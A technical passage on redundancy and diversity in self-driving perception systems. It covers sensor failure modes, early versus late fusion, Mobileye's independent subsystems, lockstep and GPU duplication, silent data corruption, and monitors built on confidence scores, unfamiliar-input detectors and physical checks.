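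The calculation is even simpler with distances from lidar. In Tempe, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 3.7 seconds, which is close because the car later slowed only slightly. But this is only the time until the car reaches the place where the woman was crossing. She was still in the next lane when the car was 243 feet away, so the channel would also have had to track her sideways movement to predict that she would be in the way.

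Each alternative has errors of its own. Free-space networks may classify a puddle as an obstacle, or the gap under a raised barrier as clear road. Occupancy networks can classify steam as solid. These errors are acceptable in a second channel if they occur on different demands from the object detector's errors. This has to be tested, and none of the works cited here measured the joint failures of an object detector and a free-space, occupancy or time-to-collision network.

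### Combining unlike answers

Before a voter can take a majority, developers have to translate the three outputs (a list of objects, a map of clear road and a time in seconds) into answers to one question, such as whether the car can safely continue along its planned path for the next three seconds.

The translation loses information and creates new shared causes of failure. If all the channels check the same planned path, and the car is about to leave it, they can all correctly report that the path is clear without checking the road the car will actually take. The translation also reduces each answer to yes or no, so any two wrong answers on the same demand are identical. Every channel also needs a threshold for when to answer no. If the developers tune all the thresholds to avoid braking for plastic bags, every channel may become slow to brake for a child in a pale coat.

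If any channel can stop the car, no majority is needed, but a false alarm from any channel will also stop it. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous because the car may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions by other vehicles, although the figures don't show how many followed unnecessary braking.

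The car in Tempe already had a second channel, Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module wasn't designed to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command takes priority.

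Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling close to the 43 mph limit of Volvo's pedestrian function. Volvo's system, like the developers' own, recognised pedestrians, so the simulation is not a clean test of a different task definition. But it shows that a channel from another company, with different rules for when to brake, might have prevented a death if the developers had found a way to combine it with their own.

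### What every task inherits

Different tasks can still come from one hazard analysis, in which developers list what could go wrong and decide what the system must do about it. Suppose they decide that the car may ignore anything less than 30 centimetres high, so that it doesn't brake for leaves and small branches. A person lying on the road may be lower than that. Annotators then leave such people unlabelled for the object detector and mark them as clear road for the free-space network. The occupancy channel discards the lowest blocks, and the time-to-collision channel filters out low objects. All four channels miss the person, and the test set contains no such case because it is based on the same analysis.

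A second team that wrote its own hazard analysis would help catch assumptions like this one, but not dangers that neither team imagines. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that nobody can write labelling instructions for unknown scenarios.

Uber already knew of the danger in Tempe. Its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and their training prepared them for it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

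## How independent are different sensors?

Cameras, lidar and radar measure the world in different ways, so a condition that blinds one may leave the others working. Low sun dazzles a camera but hardly affects a radar. But fog weakens both cameras and lidar, and a clock error or a bent mounting can spoil the data from every sensor on the car. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results on pairs of networks don't directly apply to sensors this different. The studies described below measured how accurate a car's vision remains when a sensor degrades, but not how often two sensors miss the same object.

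### What each sensor measures

A camera's lens focuses visible light onto a chip behind a mosaic of colour filters, and a built-in processor turns the readings into a picture. The picture is rich in detail but contains no distances, so software has to estimate them. Most lidars send out laser pulses and time the echoes:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A lidar echo that arrives after 400 nanoseconds comes from about 60 metres away. Thousands of these measurements in different directions form a point cloud. Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures an object's distance and direction, and the change in frequency shows how fast the object is approaching, but its output is much less detailed than a photograph.

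*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews what degrades each of these sensors. The table combines its findings with a few points that follow from how the sensors work.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses detail | Little affected, because it supplies its own light | Unaffected |
| Glare | Loses part or all of the picture | Little affected | Unaffected |
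| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and points | Little affected |
| Rain and spray | Drops on the lens hide parts of the view | Loses range and points | Slightly weaker signal, especially with water on the cover |
| Dirt or ice on the cover | Hides part of the view | Leaves a blind patch | Weaker signal |
| Dark surfaces | Hard to make out at night | Echoes may be missing | Little affected |
| Reflective surfaces | Glare and mirror images | Echoes may be missing or misplaced | Ghost objects |
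| Stationary objects | No special difficulty | No special difficulty | Hard to separate from the background |

The last row describes conventional radar, which has poor vertical resolution and may not distinguish a stopped car from the bridge above it. According to AEEmobility's trade report *Mobileye*, newer imaging radar from Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, has finer vertical resolution and can recognise stationary vehicles under a bridge.

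Lidar therefore complements a camera well at night but poorly in fog. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians a car meets are in fog. The car's camera channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and one in ten in fog. A second channel has the same miss rate in clear air, and the two channels fail independently within each kind of weather.

| Second channel's misses in fog | Both channels miss, per million pedestrians | Result of multiplying the overall miss rates |
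|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 101 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nearly all the joint failures in the top row happen in the bad conditions, as with Hughes's pumps in freezing weather. A second channel that fog doesn't affect makes joint failures about 50 times rarer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should choose a second sensor that performs well where the first is weak.

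### Causes that reach every sensor

Some causes of failure don't depend on the physics of the sensor. A parked van that hides a child from the camera usually hides her from a lidar beside the camera too. A lorry can throw mud over both sensors. Sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or an estimate of the car's position.

Possenti and colleagues note that methods for combining sensors often assume that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements fit together. They consider this reasonable for problems such as a camera facing the sun, but not for software or calibration faults. Timing faults are one example. The team's software for adding artificial faults to recorded sensor data can delay camera and lidar frames by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 11 metres.

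Calibration records where each sensor points. Vibration, heat and ageing can shift a sensor gradually, and the car keeps driving as the error grows. If a lidar turns by one degree, an object 60 metres away appears about a metre to the side, which could make a pedestrian on the road appear to be on the pavement. Each sensor still seems to work normally on its own, so Possenti and colleagues recommend checking sensors against each other. That would detect a lidar that has moved relative to the camera, but might not detect a bent roof rack that has turned both by the same amount.

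One sensor can also damage another. For example, a lidar's laser can permanently destroy pixels in a camera. Faults can also combine. A worn lidar scanner in fog may produce intermittent blind spots, which software may mistake for normal changes in the scene. Possenti and colleagues inferred such combinations from the single faults and have not calibrated their artificial faults against damaged sensors. Their list is useful for finding shared causes but not for estimating how common each one is.

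### When one sensor degrades

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, measured what happens to a combined system when one of its sensors degrades. They tested BEVFusion, a network that detects objects from camera images and lidar points together, on the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes. They blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns of dirt from real driving, to imitate a dirty or fogged lens. They removed 90% of the lidar points at random to imitate heavy rain or dense fog. The table gives the mean average precision, as a percentage.

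| Sensors in use | Undisturbed | Camera obscured | Lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.6 | 20.9 | not applicable |
| Lidar | 64.7 | not applicable | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Using both sensors helps. With only a tenth of the lidar points left, adding the camera raised the score from 34.1 to 50.1. Even an obscured camera seems to help, since lidar combined with one scored slightly higher than undisturbed lidar alone.

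Kumar and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on lidar, because removing nine-tenths of the lidar points lowered the score by 18 percentage points, while obscuring the camera lowered it by only three. The comparison is uneven, because partly blurred images retain much more information than a tenth of a point cloud. With 60% of the lidar points removed, the combined score fell by less than five percentage points. The first column supports their conclusion better, since adding the camera to the lidar raises the score by about four percentage points and adding the lidar to the camera raises it by 33.

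Random removal is also a mild imitation of bad weather. Fog mostly removes distant points, and a lump of mud removes every point in one direction, whereas random removal leaves a few points on most nearby objects. Kumar and colleagues never degraded both sensors at once, although real fog would. They used artificial damage because nuScenes has too little severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled test. According to *SAMFusion* (2025), which presents a system for bad weather, developers typically test the robustness of such methods only on good-weather data.

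These accuracy results can't be turned into a rate of coincident failure. The camera network's low score, for instance, comes partly from objects it found but placed at the wrong distance. Kumar and colleagues had both networks and the labels, so they could have counted the objects neither network reported, but they published only overall scores.

### One network or separate channels

Developers can combine sensors before or after the car has worked out what is around it. In early fusion, one learned network receives the data from all the sensors. BEVFusion processes each sensor's data a little before combining them, but it has the same important property, which is a single result that depends on everything:

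1. One network extracts features from the six camera images, and another extracts features from the lidar points.
2. The system estimates how far away each part of the images is and places the camera features on a map of the scene from above. It places the lidar features on a matching map.
3. A further network merges the two maps.
4. The last part of the network marks the objects and estimates their size, direction and speed.

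In late fusion, each set of sensors supports a complete channel:

1. A network that receives only camera images produces its own list of objects, with positions and speeds.
2. Another network does the same with only lidar or radar data.
3. Each channel judges whether the car's planned path is safe.
4. A voter combines the judgements.

Joint training can make the first design depend on one sensor. If the lidar already places nearly every object correctly, few errors remain for the camera's part of the network to correct, so training does little to improve that part's distance estimates. If all the training data come from working sensors, the merging network also isn't trained to work without the lidar or to handle data from a damaged one.

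One remedy is to hide a sensor's data during some of the training. *SARFusion* (2026) describes this and proposes another, in which the system estimates how reliable the sensors are in the current scene and then uses the camera, the lidar or both for each object. It also notes that many existing methods focus on predefined kinds of damage or on the failure of a whole sensor. A network trained to work without lidar data may still fail when the lidar returns plausible but wrong points. *RAF* (2026) notes that earlier systems for bad weather make no allowance for snow or water that covers only part of the camera's view.

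A fusion network can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Possenti and colleagues point out that a network can cope with a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty. Without a separate diagnosis, a car might drive well enough with a failing camera for weeks, and nobody would find out until the lidar failed too.

Late fusion avoids this dependence but may lose weak evidence. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a person standing at a particular spot on a dark road. The camera image contains a faint shape there, and the lidar has returned a few points. Each of these is 30 times more likely if someone is there. Either one alone raises the chance of a person to only 23%, so two channels that each report a person only when the chance is above 50% would both report a clear road. A network with access to both could multiply the evidence and arrive at 90%.

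Channels that pass on probabilities instead of a yes or no could recover some of this. But multiplying 30 by 30 assumes that the two clues are independent, and a cloud of steam could produce both. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, combining the sensors scored about four percentage points higher than lidar alone, which gives a rough idea of the possible benefit, but they did not test a late combination.

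Some cars combine sensor fusion with separate checks on each sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which has a channel that fuses all the sensors to make the ride more comfortable. The system also calculates safety limits from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. Requiring two violations prevents one faulty sensor from triggering the fallback. But if only one sensor detects a pedestrian, that won't trigger the fallback either, so the fused channel has to handle that case.

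### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye has built its self-driving design around late fusion, with a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem that each build a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. In the finished product, the camera subsystem is the main system and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup. *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the usual practice, in which different sensors supply different parts of one model, so they complement each other but cannot replace each other.

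Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made the same case for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. If mud gets on the front camera, a system that needs all three sensors probably can't interpret the scene, even if the sensors' fields of view overlap. A car with two complete subsystems could continue on the unaffected one.

Each subsystem also uses different methods for the same task. In its account of its safety methods, Mobileye says it detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in one camera's image and by triangulating between several cameras. However, darkness and glare affect both methods.

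Mobileye also says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' miss rates, which would greatly reduce the testing needed. This assumes that the subsystems fail independently, but Mobileye's account doesn't include a count of objects that both missed. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison is good, but a shared condition can still affect both phones at once, such as a tunnel that blocks their signals.

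Fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Mobileye uses one subsystem of cameras and another that combines lidar with radar, so in fog it has to rely mostly on radar. This may be why Mobileye has put so much effort into a radar that can work without cameras or lidar. Traffic lights are also a problem, because neither radar nor ordinary lidar measures colour, and the lidar-radar subsystem therefore can't tell red from green without information from elsewhere.

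The two subsystems also apply the same rules about safe distances. These rules include assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and a wrong assumption would be present in both subsystems.

By 2025, Mobileye was describing three channels, one for each type of sensor. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, from Driving Vision News, reports Shashua's warning that braking whenever any one channel signals a need to brake would triple unnecessary braking. A majority vote would avoid most of this, but it works only for yes-or-no decisions, so it can't be used for steering. Mobileye's design has a primary channel, a guardian that checks it, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects the primary. The system then fails only if at least two channels are faulty.

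### The case for cameras alone

Some developers, most famously Tesla, think a car should drive with cameras alone. Cameras are cheap and light, and they provide more information about what objects are than lidar or radar do. Using only cameras also avoids the problem of resolving disagreements between cameras and lidar.

In 2018, The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* reported Mobileye's view that cameras can provide everything a self-driving car needs to perceive, with radar and lidar as redundancy. The company also thought such a car should have at least 12 cameras. The Register noted that Mobileye's technology and patents were based on cameras, so the company had an interest in favoring them. Jon Lauckner, then chief technology officer of General Motors, told The Register that he considered lidar a critical part of the primary sensors.

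Supporters and critics of camera-only cars can agree that a car can drive on cameras most of the time, but they disagree about what should cover the remaining failures. More cameras help with a cracked lens or a blind spot but not with darkness or fog, which affect all the cameras at once. A camera-only car could slow down or stop when its view deteriorates, and if it always recognised this in time, a second type of sensor would add much less. The dangerous cases are those where the picture looks normal but the network still misses something.

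In a driver-assistance system, the driver is the second channel. Mobileye sells such a system, SuperVision, based on its camera subsystem. But people also depend on visible light, so low sun that dazzles the cameras may dazzle the driver too. A human supervisor may also be looking away from the road, as in the Tempe crash.

### When two channels disagree

A developer who adds a second type of sensor has to decide which one to trust. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem on the TIGARS project's golf cart, a modified Yamaha intended as a taxi on private land. The cart measured the distance to the vehicle ahead with a stereo camera and a lidar. The camera compared its two lenses' views, which differ more for closer objects, and the lidar timed the reflections of its laser pulses.

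The cart had no third channel to provide a majority vote when its two sensors disagreed, for example when the lidar reported 40 metres and the stereo camera reported 12. The developers therefore trusted the lidar more, provided the cart's object detection had found a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a checker. Bloomfield and colleagues say that this arrangement loses its value only where the stereo camera is right and the lidar is wrong. To find out how often that happens, the developers would need to study how the two sensors' failures are correlated.

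The cart could instead have used the shorter of the two distances. This is safer if one sensor overestimates the distance, but a false alarm from either sensor makes the cart brake. In laboratory tests, the cart sometimes judged an object at a fixed, safe distance to be too close, and a single brake command brought it to a complete stop. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest waiting for several brake commands in a row, which would filter out isolated errors but delay real braking. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes the same problem in full-size cars, where harmless differences between differently designed channels can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle.

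The laboratory tests also revealed a coincident failure. The lidar was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but it missed one there or measured its distance poorly. The testers had to move the obstacle before the lidar would trigger the brakes. This happened in a cramped room, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur on the road, but a second sensor is meant to prevent this kind of failure. The failure didn't occur in the project's simulator, so simulated tests may make two sensors look more independent than they are.

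The distance measurement also depended partly on object recognition. The developers had placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, and the recognition network often classified it as a bed. The cart gave priority to the lidar only after detecting a vehicle, so misclassifying the object could affect how the cart judged the distance to it.

Adding a radar would give the cart a third sensor and allow a majority vote. In fog, though, the camera and the lidar might both miss an obstacle and outvote the radar that had correctly detected it.

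## What do different processors and software tools protect against?

Using different processors and software tools helps protect against faults in the calculation itself, such as a chip that adds wrongly or a compiler that mistranslates the program. It does almost nothing about errors the network has learned, because both processors use the same weights and get nearly the same results. If one processor calculates a 2% probability that a wheelchair user is a person, the other might calculate 2.0001%, and both channels would report a clear road.

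Many of those faults don't require a different type of processor either. A second chip of the same type is enough if only one of the two has the defect, and running one slightly behind the other protects against some disturbances that reach both.

### Identical cores, a few cycles apart

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. In lockstep execution, two identical cores run the same program on the same inputs while a separate circuit compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one core has made an error, and the system can reset. Memory and data links don't need full duplicates because they can use error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal or repair a flipped bit.

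If the supply voltage dips just as both cores add the same two numbers, both may produce the same wrong sum, and the comparison will miss the error. Chip makers therefore start one core a few clock cycles after the other and hold back the first core's outputs until the second catches up. When the voltage dips, one core might then be adding while the other is still loading a number from memory, so any errors will probably differ.

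*Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) explains that car makers care about this because of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The standard has four integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and requires independent redundancy at the top two. Two cores that each meet ASIL B can together reach ASIL D if no single fault makes both fail in the same way. The standard gives no method for measuring whether two channels are diverse enough, so safety experts usually make a qualitative judgement.

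The delay doesn't protect against a mistake in the core's design. If the division circuit is wrong, both cores produce the same wrong result a few cycles apart, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

### Two copies on one graphics processor

The networks in a driverless car usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which has hundreds or thousands of small cores and no lockstep. A car maker can install two GPUs, or write separate software for a GPU and another kind of accelerator, but either option is expensive. Alcaide and colleagues, a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, tried to get the same protection from one ordinary GPU:

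1. A lockstep processor copies the input data into the GPU's memory twice.
2. It starts the same kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, once for each copy of the data.
3. The GPU runs both kernels.
4. The lockstep processor fetches both results and compares them.

To catch a shared fault, the two kernels must use different cores and must not do the same step at the same moment. A programmer can't simply assign them to different cores, because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its GPUs assign work to cores. The processor issues its commands one after another, so the second kernel started 9 to 18 microseconds after the first, which helps keep them from doing the same step at once. The researchers assumed that this gap lasts until the kernels finish, but they did not check.

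Whether a kernel and its copy ran on different cores depended on the kernel's size. When the two ran side by side, they used different groups of cores and took less than twice as long as a single run. Very short kernels finished before their copies started, so both could run on the same defective core. The researchers suggest running these kernels on the lockstep processor, which took about seven times as long in the one case they could test. Large kernels filled the GPU, so their copies had to wait. Splitting up the work let the copies overlap, but it made the two large kernels the researchers modified about 2.5 times slower than plain duplication. For one of these, the nn benchmark, plain duplication had already taken 32.5 times as long as a single run, partly because the doubled data no longer fitted in the GPU's fast memory.

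The group's *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems* (2019) proposes two new rules for how the GPU assigns work to two copies of a kernel. The first gives each copy half of the core groups. The second runs the copies one after the other, starting from different core groups. In simulations of 11 benchmarks, compared with running two copies under neither rule, the first rule added almost no time in nine cases and 10% in the worst case. The second added up to 99%.

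On a real GPU, running the copies one after the other hardly slowed most of the benchmarks compared with a single run, because they spent little of their total time on GPU calculation. Two that spent most of their time on it became noticeably slower, and a neural network that keeps the GPU busy would probably slow down too. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* (Andriotis et al., 2023) describes software that controls which units run each copy, so it can guarantee that the copies use different units without changing the hardware.

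### Silent errors in large fleets

A silent data corruption is a wrong result that a program delivers without crashing or reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that it can bypass error-correcting codes. These codes can protect a number in memory, but if a processor core adds incorrectly, the memory will store the wrong sum.

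Data centres provide the best evidence of how common this is. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's fleet have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. This rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate in its own fleet, about one fault per thousand devices.

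These defects are hard to find. On one of Google's platforms, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Another 10% were found only by checks that software teams had built into their own services. Manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of the selected chips that Google returned to them.

Defective machine-learning chips produced wrong outputs at a median rate of 916,000 per billion hours of checked running, or about one every 45 days per chip. If one chip in 1,000 is defective, a cluster of 16,000 has 16 defective chips and gets a wrong output about every three days. This roughly matches reported experience. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week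 or two while training Gemini. Many wrong outputs presumably don't interrupt training.

The risk looks much smaller for a single car. A network that processes ten images a second on a typical defective chip would make a wrong calculation about once in 39 million images, and only one chip in 1,000 is defective. The invented detector that misses every wheelchair user fails once in 10,000 images, on every chip. The comparison is very rough, because Google measured training workloads and some defective chips are far worse than the median. But it suggests that most of the money should go toward protecting against learned errors.

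The fleet figures are also much stronger evidence for adding a second chip than for making that chip a different type. Mitra and colleagues counted manufacturing defects, which differ from chip to chip, and left out design bugs, so their figures don't measure how often two chips of the same type would make the same mistake.

### When a hardware fault becomes a learned one

Ma and colleagues trained the same models on healthy servers and on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. When they compared the results of each part of the network separately, three of the faulty servers made no errors, while the worst got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Another comparison showed that one server rarely erred when they paused to check results after each part of the network, but erred at every training step when they checked only once per step.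 They think the pauses reduced the load on the chips.

Faulty servers are hard to detect from the loss, the usual measure of training progress. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on healthy and faulty servers, although the weights drifted apart. When they adapted an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's model. Their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong on a test where the healthy server's model got 91% right.

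A developer would notice a model that always fails, but might miss one that has become slightly worse at handling rare cases. If both channels then use that model's weights, they will have the same defect even if they run on different chips.

Ma and colleagues tried to detect the errors with checksums, which test a large calculation against a smaller one that should give a matching total, but found the checksums unreliable. They suggest having a spare group of chips repeat part of the training and comparing the results. Meta describes a similar method, in which extra servers repeat randomly chosen steps and training halts if the results differ. Meta says this makes training robust but requires more equipment and major changes to the training software.

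### Compilers, libraries and converted models

Several programs handle a model before it runs on a chip. Developers define and train it in a framework such as PyTorch, a converter may change its format, a compiler turns it into instructions, and the chip maker's library supplies routines for the heaviest calculations. A bug in any of these programs affects every device that uses that program. For example, a routine might mishandle the last row of an image only when the number of rows is odd.

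Developers can look for such bugs by running the same weights through two frameworks and investigating any image on which the outputs differ by more than rounding error would explain. This comparison doesn't need labels, so it can use far more images than an ordinary test. It can't find learned errors, because both frameworks reproduce them. The frameworks also may not be fully independent, since on the same type of chip both may call the same library from the chip maker.

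Conversion can damage a model even if no program has a bug. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and then convert the weights to 8-bit integers, which take less memory and run faster on small devices. A common method divides the range of the weights into equal steps:

step = largest weight / 127

If the largest weight in a group is 1, the step is about 0.0079, and a weight of 0.02 rounds to three steps, or 0.024. If one unusual weight in the group is 10, the step grows to 0.079 and the weight of 0.02 rounds to zero, so the network may lose whatever it detected with that weight.

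Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage. If one test image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, a converted model that misses all of them scores only 0.1 percentage points lower than the original. A better check would be to list every image that the original got right and the converted model gets wrong. Mistakes in the software around the model can do more harm, such as when the converted model takes colour values in the order blue, green, red but the camera supplies them as red, green, blue.

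A second channel with its own converter and compiler would probably not have the same bugs or lose the same weights. None of the works cited here measured how often two toolchains produce different outputs from the same model, so it is hard to say how much protection this adds.

### How far apart can two correct answers be?

The order of a calculation can affect its result, because computers round at each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and compilers add numbers in different orders, so two correct channels can disagree slightly. Alcaide and colleagues had to allow for small deviations even between two copies on one GPU.

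Ma and colleagues avoided this by using identical hardware and a compiler that fixes the order of the instructions. All their healthy servers gave exactly the same results, so any difference had to be an error. A developer who switches to a different chip or toolchain loses this very sensitive test and has to set a tolerance for differences instead.

Suppose two correct channels, one of them with 8-bit weights, sometimes differ by half a metre in their estimate of the distance to a pedestrian. The tolerance then has to be at least half a metre, and a fault that adds 40 centimetres will go unnoticed. With three channels, the voter could use the middle estimate, which limits the harm one bad channel can do but doesn't show which channel is bad. Correct channels can also disagree on yes-or-no answers. If the car brakes when the chance of a person is above 50%, one correct channel may calculate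 49.9% and another 50.1%, so only the second would call for braking.

Real faults can cause errors of very different sizes. On one of the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues tested, the average error among the wrong values never exceeded 2%, while on another it reached trillions of times the correct value. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a production-class GPU. Some corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", which software can easily recognise as wrong. Others flipped bits within a number, usually more than one at a time, and the result can still look like an ordinary number.

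*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes comparing what the outputs mean instead of their exact values. For example, two channels might count as agreeing if both report a pedestrian in roughly the same place with enough confidence. The method also uses data diversity, such as adding a little random noise to the input, so that identical networks on identical chips perform different calculations. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* software likewise aims to protect against both hardware faults and wrong predictions. As with data diversity in general, any help with wrong predictions is probably limited to borderline images.

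Comparing only the meanings of two chips' outputs misses any fault that hasn't yet changed the answer, but a developer could also record the small differences. Mitra and colleagues found that defective chips err repeatedly, so a chip whose outputs keep differing slightly from its partner's probably needs replacing before it makes an error that matters.

### Which combination covers which faults

The table shows whether two channels on separate chips would probably disagree when a fault occurs. Its entries are based on how the faults arise, because most of these combinations have no measured rates.

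| Fault | Everything the same, run out of step | Different tools | Different chip type and tools | Different model, same chip type and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in one chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake in the chip's design | No | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Compiler or library bug | No | Usually, unless they share a library | Usually | Sometimes |
| Conversion error | No | Usually, if each channel has its own conversion | Usually, if each channel has its own conversion | Sometimes |
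| Weights damaged in training | No | No | No | Usually, if trained separately |
| Learned error | No | No | No | Sometimes |

A different model sometimes exposes a chip or compiler fault because it performs different calculations and may not trigger the same bug. It is also the only change in the table that addresses learned errors, though networks trained separately on the same data still share most of them. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), also from the Barcelona group, argue in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with safety standards.

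Developers can combine exact comparison with different models. Each channel can run its own network twice on identical hardware and compare the two results bit for bit, which catches even small corruptions. The voter can then compare the channels by meaning, with a tolerance wide enough for two different networks. This requires four runs instead of two, so it might be practical only for the networks that decide when to brake.

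## What do self-checks and non-learned methods add?

A second channel can be a monitor, which judges or limits another channel's output without performing the full task, so it can be small and cheap. A monitor that relies on the model's own confidence, or on a detector trained on the same data, mostly catches borderline and unusual cases and misses the model's confident errors. A monitor that relies on something else, such as a physical limit, can catch some of those errors too. If a monitor is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, developers can multiply two probabilities in a way that would be wrong for two complex channels.

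### Confidence scores

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a score, and the scores add up to 100%. The simplest monitor compares the highest score with a threshold. If the threshold is 95% and a train's obstacle detector gives "track clear" a score of 97%, the train carries on. If the score is 90%, the train slows down or alerts a person.

Developers can calibrate a model's confidence scores to match its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. *Planning for Mistakes* treats this as the best case, and even then the match holds only on average. Suppose a detector answers "clear" with 99.9% confidence on 100,000 images and is wrong on 100 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on these images, but all 100 errors could be on images of wheelchair users.

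A network's confidence score comes from the same weights, training images and camera as its answer, so the two share nearly every cause of failure. If the network never learned to recognise half-hidden people, there is no reason to expect a low score when one appears. A second network's confidence may not help much either, because Gottschalk and colleagues found that confident networks nearly always shared their errors. Still, a threshold on the score catches some borderline images and needs almost no extra resources, so there is little reason to leave it out.

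### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor examines the input instead of the answer. A learned detector might summarise each training image as a list of numbers, often taken from inside the monitored model, and raise an alarm when a new image's numbers are far from those of every training image. Hand-written checks are simpler. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests checking for very dark, blurry or low-contrast images, on which a train's obstacle detector is likely to do badly. The train can then slow down or use a backup.

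A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can catch a confident error on something new, such as a unicyclist. But if it uses the model's internal values, it can't react to anything the model ignores. The detector also can't catch an error the model learned from familiar images. For example, if a labelling rule leaves out wheelchair users, the training images may still contain hundreds of them, so the detector wouldn't flag a new one as unfamiliar.

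For this reason, a detector can do very well in tests on unfamiliar images and still miss most of the model's errors. In an invented example, a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones, and these rates are the same whether or not the model gets the image right.

| Images | Number | Flagged | Model errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10,000 | 9,500 | 300 | 285 |
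| Familiar | 990,000 | 19,800 | 700 | 14 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 1,000 | 299 |

This detector catches only 30% of the model's errors, and it raises 98 alarms for each error it catches, because the model handles most unfamiliar images correctly. At ten images a second, an alarm would sound about every three and a half seconds. Yet a report could truthfully claim that the detector detects 95% of unfamiliar images with 2% false alarms. Developers therefore need to test such a detector on the model's actual errors and count every alarm on a correctly handled image as false.

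### Checks that use other information

Some tasks are much easier to check than to perform. For example, a program can check a square root by squaring it. Powell and colleagues describe several ways to use this, including recovery blocks, in which a program's result has to pass an acceptance test. If the result fails, differently written programs try in turn until a result passes or no programs are left. The main causes of failure in recovery blocks are related faults in two of the programs or in a program and the test. In software that checks itself, the main cause is weak checks.

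There is no equivalent of squaring for a photograph. As *Planning for Mistakes* points out, if a system could easily recognise a wrong prediction, it might not need the model at all. Monitors therefore tend to use indirect evidence:

- Physical limits. A pedestrian can't move 20 metres in the tenth of a second between two images, so a track that jumps this far must be wrong. An incorrect position that is physically possible passes the check.
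- Maps. A map can show that a reported lorry would be standing inside a building. It can't show who is on the road today, and it may be out of date.
- Consistency over time. If a person appears in five images and vanishes in the sixth without leaving the view, the detector has probably missed them. But a person whom it misses in every image causes no inconsistency. In Tempe, where the software kept changing the woman's category, a rule to slow down after several changes might have helped.
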